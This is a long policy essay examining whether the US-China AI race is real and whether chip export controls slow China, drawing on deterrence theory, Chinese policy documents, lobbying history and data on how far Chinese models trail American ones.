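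Even without theft, a leader's progress can help its rivals, because they learn a lot from knowing that something works. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, give the example of o1, the first OpenAI model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but competitors could now see that the approach was worth pursuing. China's DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later.

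Arbel and Tokson discuss two technological leads that have lasted for decades. Few countries can build stealth aircraft, and fewer still can make the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, because both require enormous investment and manufacturing knowledge that nobody can learn from a paper. They think AI is different because its ideas spread through publications, public access to models and researchers who change jobs. The ideas do spread this way, but the chips are made with those same ultraviolet machines. An American lead that depended on chips could therefore last much longer than one that depended on a clever training method, which is a good reason for supporters of restriction to concentrate on chips.

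Anthropic is also trying to stop its ideas from spreading. McCandlish defended the redactions partly by arguing that publishing the causes of the acceleration might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, a spy could shrink the lead considerably by stealing a few pages.

Believers in an intelligence explosion can answer that copying takes time, and that once progress is fast enough, even a short lag will leave a vast gap in capability. Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress would accelerate for long. Under the scaling laws, each further improvement takes a much larger increase in compute, so AI researchers would have to find improvements faster than the improvements get harder to find. They would also eventually run short of chips and electricity. Nobody knows whether faster research would outweigh these limits.

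Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reply that a country can dominate others with AI only if it controls the AI, and that an intelligence explosion makes losing control more likely. This makes lasting Chinese domination less likely, but it is not very reassuring, because losing control of the AI would still be a disaster for others as well as for the Chinese government.

### Nuclear weapons

Even an enormous lead in AI might not let one nuclear power dominate another. The political scientist James Fearon argues this in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND. Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the cities behind it. A nuclear power can destroy the cities without winning on the battlefield, so a weak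 country can deter a strong one. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its bombs make it quite safe from invasion. To overcome this kind of deterrent, AI would have to let its owner destroy virtually all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or stop virtually all of them from arriving.

In a surprise attack, the attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at nearly the same moment. Thousands of things, many of them dependent on machinery, would have to go right, and nobody could test the plan against the real target. An AI could simulate the attack, but its owner would have no good way to tell whether the simulation was accurate. Even an attacker with an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 weapons would destroy them all only about 13 per cent of the time, and a single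 remaining weapon could destroy a city. The defender can lower those odds further by adding decoys or moving its weapons at random.

Fearon argues that an attacker could not disarm an enemy by hacking alone, even though AI is already good at it. Hacking would disable the enemy's command system only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. A worried government could also cut its nuclear systems off from outside networks more thoroughly and send orders using printed tables of random codes.

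He finds a perfect defence even less likely. Missiles that change course unpredictably, together with large numbers of decoys, could overwhelm a very good defence. A government could also smuggle in small nuclear devices, just as smugglers get large quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel long distances by itself. A country wouldn't need AGI for any of these countermeasures.

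People who expect superintelligence may object that Fearon underestimates what it could do. He admits that an AI able to brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of nuclear weapons would defeat his argument, though he suspects that nuclear weapons would then be a fairly minor problem. He also points out that if we assume AI could have any power the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to destroy all such AI research everywhere, including our own, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with the result. That conclusion counts against using superintelligence to argue that America should win.

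Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry, more modestly, that AI could make submarines and mobile launchers easier to find, and that fast swarms of autonomous weapons could destroy command posts before anyone reacted. Governments might be more willing to fire first if they believed, even mistakenly, that a rival could do this. Fearon accepts that AI could somewhat improve the odds of a first strike succeeding and that the resulting arms race would be expensive and dangerous, but a somewhat better chance of surviving a nuclear war falls far short of being able to dominate the other side.

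Fearon's argument seems convincing against the fear that Beijing could take over the United States, which has a large nuclear arsenal spread across submarines, aircraft and silos. It is much less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons, such as Taiwan, which also lacks a firm American promise to defend it. Fearon says that AI could help China disable American forces early in an attack on the island. Nuclear threats are also believable only when the stakes are very high. No president would start a nuclear war over a lost export market, or probably over a hacked power grid, so a country with much better AI could gain a lot without giving its rival enough reason to use nuclear weapons.

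### How quickly armies absorb new technology

Anthropic argues that a government with a new AI capability could deploy it "in weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI, thinks the important effects will take much longer. He studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, can be used in many industries, and found that all of them spread slowly. Armies took decades to adopt electricity, and they gained more from better communications, transport and logistics than from the new weapons that attracted attention.

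If AI follows this pattern, inventing it a year early will matter less than using it well. Ding thinks China is comparatively bad at this. It has strong cloud computing companies, such as Alibaba, but its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate.

Ding allows that self-improving AI could break the pattern. He doubts it partly because of an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising the AI. Ding asks how long a whole army would take to make similar changes. A reader commented on the article that, apart from one sentence, Ding dismisses recursive self-improvement. That criticism seems fair. A better AI might clean up its own slop, and METR published its evidence of faster progress about five months after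 Ding wrote.

But faster research doesn't remove every cause of delay. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm is useless until somebody builds the factories, and that thousands of decisions about production and training involve people with conflicting interests. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, adds that the American military can take more than a year to certify a model for secret work. He cites reports that the military used a 20-month-old model to plan recent operations in Iran. A military that uses AI that old gains little from a six-month lead in inventing it. In an emergency, a government could cut paperwork and accept more risk, so it could possibly deploy software on existing equipment within weeks. New equipment would take longer, even with very clever AI.

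### What the winner would do next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks what the United States would do if it got AGI a year before China. China would know that AGI was possible, could copy or steal some of the methods, and would have an overwhelming reason to hurry. The United States could try to wreck Chinese AI projects by hacking, seek United Nations approval for air strikes, share the technology to buy China off, or enjoy very fast economic growth until Chinese AGI arrived. Gwern suspects that governments would choose whatever was easiest. Asking the AGI for a plan wouldn't help if the United States was unwilling to carry out any of the plans that could work.

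The Americans built the atomic bomb out of fear that Hitler would get it first. After 1945 they had a monopoly on it, which Graylin notes lasted only four years. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could catch up. An attack might have preserved the monopoly, but no American government was going to launch one. Arbel and Tokson conclude that an AI lead could become permanent only if the winner conquered its rival, destroyed its ability to do AI research, or threatened it with annihilation.

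Supporters of racing have two replies. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once its leaders could see that they were losing. This plan requires only a strong bargaining position, but it depends on Beijing accepting the terms before it catches up. Amodei replies that the lead might last because AI keeps improving itself. A rival a year behind would then stay a year behind, as in the example of the two labs, while the gap in capability grew. This answers Gwern only if the extra capability lets the leader do something that nuclear weapons can't deter.

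The question is just as hard for people who fear a Chinese victory. If a Chinese lab reached AGI first, American labs would probably be close behind. Beijing would have to stop them to make its lead permanent, and would risk provoking a country that could destroy every large Chinese city. Someone who believes that Xi Jinping would take that risk can still defend the strong version of premise 2, but the argument then depends mostly on a belief about Xi, who has so far been much more cautious than that.

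### A lead without dominance

A weaker version of premise 2 holds up much better against these objections. A country with better AI would probably grow faster, make better weapons and run more effective cyberattacks. Fearon expects AI to make targeting more accurate, and possibly to give a large short-term advantage to a country that could disable its enemy's military communications while protecting its own. He suspects that the biggest military effect may come from using AI to make an arms industry far more productive. Arbel and Tokson call an American lead "worth having", though no different in kind from a lead in any other competitive industry. That understates its importance, given how much a lead in AI might help the Chinese army in a war over Taiwan.

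China could also get more from AI than the United States does, even if American models stay slightly better. In January 2025, Amodei argued that if China's AI were equally good, the country might take a commanding lead in everything, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a larger industrial base. Graylin, who opposes most of the current controls, provides some of the best evidence for this, noting that China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations and builds more new electricity capacity each year than all other countries together. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the RAND collection, suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy it, expecting to make better use of it.

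Ding's figure for cloud computing counts against this view, but it measures how businesses adopt software, and a war over Taiwan would depend heavily on drones and missiles. China's robots and power stations are probably a better guide to its capacity to make those weapons than its cloud subscriptions are. It is quite possible that China would adopt AI more slowly than the US in offices but faster in factories.

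If so, who gets there first matters less than the argument for restriction usually assumes. A six-month delay would do little to stop a country that planned to copy the leader and then outproduce it. The United States would have to keep China far enough behind, for long enough, to offset China's manufacturing advantage, and that would be much harder than winning by a few months.

A gradual advantage would still justify some restriction. The United States could reasonably refuse the Chinese army chips that would improve its missiles, and limit sales of the machines that make such chips, if the benefit outweighs the lost trade and the encouragement to Chinese chipmakers. A gradual advantage would not justify sabotage or military strikes, which could start the war they were meant to make less dangerous. The United States also has other ways to protect Taiwan. Fearon recommends investing in backup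 communications and relying more on submarines, bombers and mobile launchers, which are hard to target. These measures would help even if export controls failed.

Believing that one country would dominate also makes waiting seem much more dangerous. If the first country to reach some threshold will rule the others for good, a government that waits for better evidence may never get another chance to act. But a government can start with moderate controls if the advantage builds up over years, and tighten them when it sees Chinese forces gaining from AI.

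## Whether China is racing, and how Washington came to think so

Washington fears a race to AGI, but a government can want a strong AI industry without trying to reach AGI first. Many Americans still treat the first half of premise 4, that China is trying to build very powerful AI, as too obvious to check, because Chinese officials call AI a field of strategic rivalry and Chinese laboratories trail American ones by only months.

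A government racing to AGI and one just catching up would both subsidise chipmakers, train engineers and complain about export controls. They would behave differently when AI conflicted with something else they wanted. A government that expected AGI to settle the balance of power would concentrate its scarce chips in one or two laboratories, buy more from anyone who would sell them, keep its best models secret and tolerate high unemployment. A government that was catching up would spread its money across many industries and accept slower progress at the frontier in return for independence or social peace.

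### The party leadership

Xi Jinping clearly thinks AI is very important. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 mentions it 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan (VandeHei 2026, *Inside China's mind on AI*). But the plan makes only a cautious promise on AGI, to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as quoted in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Transformer's critical history of the race story. The Chinese term also translates as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so the line may refer to AI with many uses rather than to AGI in the American sense.

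Xi's speeches don't settle whether China is racing. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that AI should always stay under human control. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that he also criticised countries that put their own security above that of others, a criticism aimed at American chip controls. A commentary by the state news agency Xinhua quotes him saying that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo. A leader whose country was behind in a race would also call for cooperation, because it helps whoever is behind.

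The closest thing to talk of a race came in September, when Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI the main battleground of technological competition and a new arena of rivalry between great powers (Miele, 2026, *La strategia cinese per l'IA*). But VandeHei notes that Chen also warned about "cognitive warfare", in which foreigners might use AI to turn Chinese opinion against the party. Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a research institute with links to Chinese intelligence, had similar worries in November. *Responsável defende uso de IA para conter riscos* (Hoje Macau, 2026) describes his proposal for a national network that would use AI to detect threats in real time. An official who expected superintelligence soon would probably ask for more than threat detection.

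In mid-November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for a slowdown, and it may express only the journal's own view. If the leadership comes to believe in an intelligence explosion, it could act cautiously or try to start one first.

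### What the ministries do

The government's "AI Plus" programme, launched in August 2025, is the best guide to what Chinese ministries want. It aims to put AI to work in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in it. The name recalls "Internet Plus", a 2015 programme to get businesses online. The AI Plus target is 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, though Minval Politika's summary of a Foreign Policy article says nobody is sure what the percentages measure. China's top planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

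Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. The spending figures in his testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), support this claim. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, roughly $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026.

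State money closes some of this gap. The Greek news site enikos.gr, citing the New York Times, reports an estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages less than $8 billion a year, although most of it probably came in the later years. In 2025 the government and state banks pledged hundreds of billions more.

Much of the state's effort goes into chips. Chan calls China's drive for a self-sufficient chip industry "Manhattan Project-like". According to Miele, the latest round of the national chip fund, in 2024, was worth $47.5 billion, while a national AI fund set up in early 2025 got $8.2 billion. A country racing to AGI would need those chips, but so would one that wanted to make its own phones, cars and missiles without relying on the United States. The chip drive therefore shows that China wants independence, but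 it is much weaker evidence that China is racing to AGI.

How Beijing uses its computing power would be a better sign. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, notes that the five-year plan centralises decisions about where companies may build data centres. Choosing sites is a much smaller step than giving most of the country's chips to one laboratory for a state AGI project, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do that. Such a move would probably involve the National Development and Reform Commission, because it approves AI data centres and tracks their capacity.

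Beijing has also put other goals ahead of faster AI. It has discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, which its laboratories could use, and has publicised court rulings that protect workers whose employers replaced them with AI. Companies that must keep paying those workers have less reason to buy AI, which leaves laboratories with less income to spend on bigger models. A few rulings may not change much in practice. But youth unemployment is around 19 per cent, and a government that cared about AGI above all would be unlikely to publicise rulings that discourage automation.

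The programme's results are less impressive than its targets. Minval Politika's summary of a Foreign Affairs article says that hospitals and local governments hurried to install DeepSeek's model in 2025. Many put it on standalone machines that they never connected to their other software, and some rural hospitals still kept patient records on paper. Even if China is aiming at adoption, it may still be worse at it than the United States.

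China's military interest in AI is separate from any race to AGI. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as being on the horizon, and Chinese planners have since made AI a standard part of military modernisation. But an army doesn't need AGI for command, targeting or drones, and it would want better drones even if no one were racing to build AGI.

### What the laboratories want

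China's AI laboratories come closest to Washington's picture of a race. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. AI SnackBytes' *While US Is Chasing AGI, China is Building ASI (aka AI Plus)* quotes Alibaba's Eddie Wu as saying that AGI is now a certainty and only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". But jacquesthibs gets the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

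These ambitions are probably sincere, although Chinese executives, like American ones, have investors to impress. Californian companies with the same ambitions have so far been much better funded. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think that AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. If they are right, robots are a better investment than ever larger language models. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) that safety should come before superintelligence. By contrast, the Russian news site sia.ru reports that Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee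 on AI, said that "development is the main thing" and that fears of losing control don't justify holding AI back.

Engineers in these laboratories told Mint that they are still catching up and that the end of the world feels like a first-world problem. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, concluded that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI" and that the actual race was between American companies. By September 2026, this view had begun to seem a little dated. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), which draws on interviews with a dozen specialists, describes China's disbelief in AGI as something experts had insisted on "for a long time".

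So some Chinese laboratories are trying to build AGI, and the government is helping the whole AI industry without having made AGI a national goal. This is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. The first is that China's choices may reflect its shortages. Chan attributes the emphasis on efficiency and adoption partly to a lack of chips and capital, and a government with plenty of both might choose differently. China's refusal of H200 chips counts against this explanation, though not decisively, since officials who expected AGI in fifteen years might also give up a little computing power now to have their own supply of chips later.

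The second reason is that a government can change its intentions faster than it can build data centres. If Xi decided next year that AGI mattered more than anything else, he could take over a private laboratory with very little resistance. Supporters of restriction can therefore give up the claim that China is racing and argue instead that it could start at short notice. This version of premise 4 is easier to defend. It supports measures that take years to have an effect, such as limits on chipmaking machines, but gives much less support to drastic ones, because Washington would be acting against a decision that Beijing hasn't made.

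### How the race story spread

The story of the race began in 2017, when China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer describes how American companies used the plan. Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The next year Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

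Defence contractors had a more direct interest. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. That claim is hard to reconcile with the investment figures unless he meant only military spending. Scale won a Pentagon contract worth $249 million in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

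The story became official policy largely through the National Security Commission on AI. Congress had created the commission, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In 2021 its members called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Some people associated with the commission then joined the Biden administration, which announced broad controls on chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022. Tarun Chhabra, an official who worked on those controls, later used much of the same reasoning in testimony for Anthropic.

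In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, technology analyst Paul Triolo describes where that reasoning came from. Researchers worried about AI safety had first proposed controlling compute to stop anyone, including terrorists, from misusing advanced AI. In 2021 and 2022 the focus shifted to China. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the idea spread through the Biden administration that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever got it first would have a lasting advantage. By January 2025, Axios reporters were saying that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff "came back to China".

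Under Trump, Washington still saw AI as a race with China, but its policy changed. The day after the inauguration, Wang published a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". That June, Axios' *Trump's America-First AI risk* (2025) repeated the view in Washington that American economic and military dominance would disappear if China gained a decisive advantage. The administration released its AI Action Plan in July. Yet some of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, defined winning as getting the world to run on American technology.

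Companies also used the story of a race with China to argue against regulation at home. Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned on a website that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the website. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the Action Plan, including as a reason to let AI companies train on copyrighted work.

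People have therefore used the same story to argue for selling China fewer chips and for selling it more, and for a bigger state role in AI as well as for less regulation. That should make anyone suspicious of how the story is used, because when a claim about China supports whatever its speaker already wanted, listeners have probably stopped asking what exactly it means. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, also sees continuity across three American administrations. In an interview published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, she said they had differed in emphasis but had all treated China as the most important competitor in AI.

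Even Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, has changed his emphasis. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 he warned that "superintelligence is arriving" and urged the industry to put safety first.

### Whether anybody checked

Critics say that Washington accepted all this with very little scrutiny. Triolo claims that the designers of the chip controls did not try to consult a wider group of people who understood Chinese politics, supply chains and the chip business. Transformer cites WIRED reporting that traces the key work to several people who had overlapped at one Washington research centre and one White House office. A shared assumption could go unchallenged in a small group with similar views. But outsiders haven't seen the classified assessments, and the officials may have argued about China's intentions more than the public record suggests.

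Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that on a trip to Washington, she asked people who wanted a bigger lead over China how big it should be, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, and resources for useful capabilities. Anyone who reasons this way can keep finding new evidence of a Chinese threat without learning whether the gap has grown or shrunk.

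The critics are also less independent of one another than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the Wire China essay and the research paper that Transformer's history draws on, and Triolo has written with Graylin, another opponent of the controls. The Transformer article is more persuasive because it criticises people with ties to its own funder. It discloses that Transformer's main funder, a foundation, also funded two of the research organisations that the article describes as shaping Biden's policy.

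Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* goes much further and calls the Chinese threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation". This is hard to believe. Some of the people who shaped the Biden controls came from research on catastrophic risks and had no chips or software to sell. Anthropic also gave up revenue by turning away Chinese-owned customers, which suggests that its concern is sincere.

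A source with an interest in a claim can still be right about it. The early warnings that Chinese companies would soon be close behind the best American ones in AI have held up fairly well. They were easy to dismiss in 2018, but by September 2026 most experts who spoke to VandeHei put the gap at about half a year. The claims about China's intentions have held up badly, above all Altman's claim that China had a secret Manhattan Project for AI, for which nobody has produced evidence in nine years. Like the lobbyists, critics who concentrate on the lobbyists' motives tend not to separate the claims about capability from those about intention.

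### The bomber gap and the missile gap

The United States has misjudged a rival's plans in this way before. In 1956 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have up to 800 heavy bombers by about 1960, but the Soviets ended up with fewer than 200. Fears of a missile gap followed. According to Minval Politika's summary of the Foreign Policy article, the US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed Soviet territory, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now put the number at about four.

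The analysts judged fairly well what Soviet factories could produce, but they wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders would produce it. Someone who counts Chinese power stations, engineers and chip subsidies and concludes that China is racing to AGI is making a very similar inference from capacity to intention.

The missile comparison works less well for AI capability. Nobody in Washington could inspect a Soviet missile, but anyone can download and test many of the best Chinese models, so an error as large as estimating 500 missiles when there were four is very unlikely. China could be hiding a much better model, but it would also have to hide the chips and electricity needed to train it.

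The aftermath of the missile gap is awkward for both sides of the argument. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and kept building missiles after he learned that it didn't exist. The United States eventually deployed about 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built so many of its own that by around 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Within a decade there was a real race, and it was no less dangerous for having started with an American mistake. Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to build, including their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so they might not have stopped at a few missiles even if Kennedy had.

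### Did American policy make China race?

Arbel and Tokson describe the AI race as a belief that could come true because people act on it. Scholars of international relations call this mechanism a security dilemma. One country takes a step it considers defensive, its rival sees a threat and responds, and the first country takes the response as proof that it was right to worry. Triolo likewise calls the race a self-fulfilling prophecy.

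There is decent evidence that American policy had this effect in chips. Chan says two waves of controls, under Trump's first administration and then Biden, put China's chip programme "into high gear". The national chip fund's size fits his account. It had $20 billion in its first phase in 2014, $29.5 billion in 2019, after the first controls on Chinese telecoms companies, and $47.5 billion in 2024, after the Biden controls.

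But the first phase came eight years before the Biden controls, when China already aimed to become a leader in every major part of the chip industry by 2030. Beijing also spent heavily to dominate electric cars, batteries and solar panels, even though the United States had no comparable controls on those. It seems likely that China would have built up its chip industry anyway, and that the controls made it do so faster and with less concern for cost.

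The controls could have the opposite effect on AGI. Yang Jianlei, writing in the party magazine *Hongqi Wengao* in June 2026, argued that outside pressure would free China from the Western habit of piling up computing power and electricity, and push it towards a path that suits its own strengths. If Chinese policymakers take that path, the controls will have made China race harder for chips while steering it away from the kind of AGI race Washington had in mind.

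American talk may matter more here than American controls. When the Action Plan came out, the policy researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant remarked that its opening line about a race for "global dominance" made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. That is only one person's remark, but it shows how talk of a race could bring one about, by weakening the people in Beijing who would argue for caution. Chinese officials may also have learned to take AGI seriously from American executives who keep announcing it, or from using the models.

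Records of why Chinese leaders made particular decisions would best separate these causes, but they may stay secret for decades. Until then, the timing of Chinese spending can help. If American policy is the main cause, spending should jump after new controls and go mostly to whatever Washington has just restricted. If China is responding to the technology, spending should jump after breakthroughs such as ChatGPT, regardless of who made them or what controls were in place. Beijing's response when Washington loosens controls is also useful evidence. Its cool response to the H200 suggests that looser controls no longer do much to slow the chip programme, either because China always wanted independence or because it learned from the controls not to rely on American suppliers.

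Supporters of restriction can reply that the cause no longer matters. If China is now determined to make its own chips, lifting the controls won't change its mind, and the United States has to deal with China as it is now. This is a fair point about the chip programme, where most of China's reaction has already happened, but it is much weaker for AGI, because Beijing apparently hasn't made up its mind and American policy could still influence it.

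## Whether restrictions slow China down

If Beijing decided to race, its laboratories would need far more computing power than they have, and the chips that suit them best are American designs. That dependence is the main reason to believe premise 5, that restriction can stop or delay China. It also matters for the second half of premise 4, because a country without enough chips may fail however hard it tries. Washington has restricted China's access to these chips for four years, but most of the evidence from that period can be interpreted in more than one way.

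### How a chip control works

An AI laboratory uses chips to run experiments, train models and serve customers. Researchers test new methods on small models before committing to a large training run, so with fewer chips they test fewer ideas and find improvements more slowly. Their largest training runs are also smaller, which under the scaling laws means weaker models. Every answer a model gives also takes computing power, so a laboratory short of chips has to limit how much its customers can use its models, which leaves it less money for the next one.

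Some critics argue that a shortage of compute makes engineers inventive. Anthropic answers that clever methods multiply the compute a laboratory has but don't replace it, and that finding them takes experiments, which also need compute. That seems right for a laboratory working alone, but the need for experiments is a much smaller problem for one that can copy methods discovered elsewhere.

The effect should build up slowly, because chips already in China keep working after a ban. A laboratory that stocked up beforehand is little affected at first and falls behind only as its American rivals install newer chips. The United States also restricts chipmaking machines, to stop Chinese factories from making replacements. Anthropic points out that China can't get extreme ultraviolet machines and can't yet make large quantities of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

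### The controls since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first broad export controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Its 2023 rule tightened the limits, partly to catch slightly slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China. In December 2024, the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American control over chipmaking equipment that foreign companies produce with American technology.

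The Biden administration went further in January 2025, just before leaving office, with its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up tiered licensing worldwide. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, describes the restrictions as having expanded "in fits and starts" since 2022.

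The biggest reversal came in December 2025, when Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chip. His announcement followed a meeting with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on 15 January. Officials, whose default had been to refuse licences for such chips, would now judge each application separately. Nvidia could send China no more than half the quantity it had sold for use in the United States, an independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and buyers had to screen anyone using them remotely. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped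 US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports.

Beijing then kept most of the chips out of mainland China. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each.

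CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a July report that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference (running a finished model). This compromise makes sense for Beijing because foreign chips would go to the job that Chinese chips do worst, and Huawei would keep most of its customers.

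On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, did not explain the decision. But Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TechCrunch that China had largely refused deliveries even before then (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026).

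The shortage of chips in China at the end of 2026 was therefore partly Beijing's doing. CNA reports that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s in late October, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Washington had legalised sales of the H200 during that year, so its ban on the chip can't explain the rise. The price shows that Chinese companies badly want these chips, whatever their government prefers.

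Congress is now trying to make such reversals harder. In early December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The AI Overwatch Act would block, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable, and the Match Act would press allies to sell China fewer chipmaking tools. None of the three was law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

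A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, has moved more slowly. It would let the Commerce Department regulate Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by May. In December, The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* still described it as pending. By then, the AI Overwatch Act contained provisions with much the same purpose.

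### How far behind China is

Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests of AI models into one index. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months, and every model to top the index in that time was American.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested only hacking skills. Two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. Both Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the comparison leaves out any better model that a Chinese laboratory keeps private.

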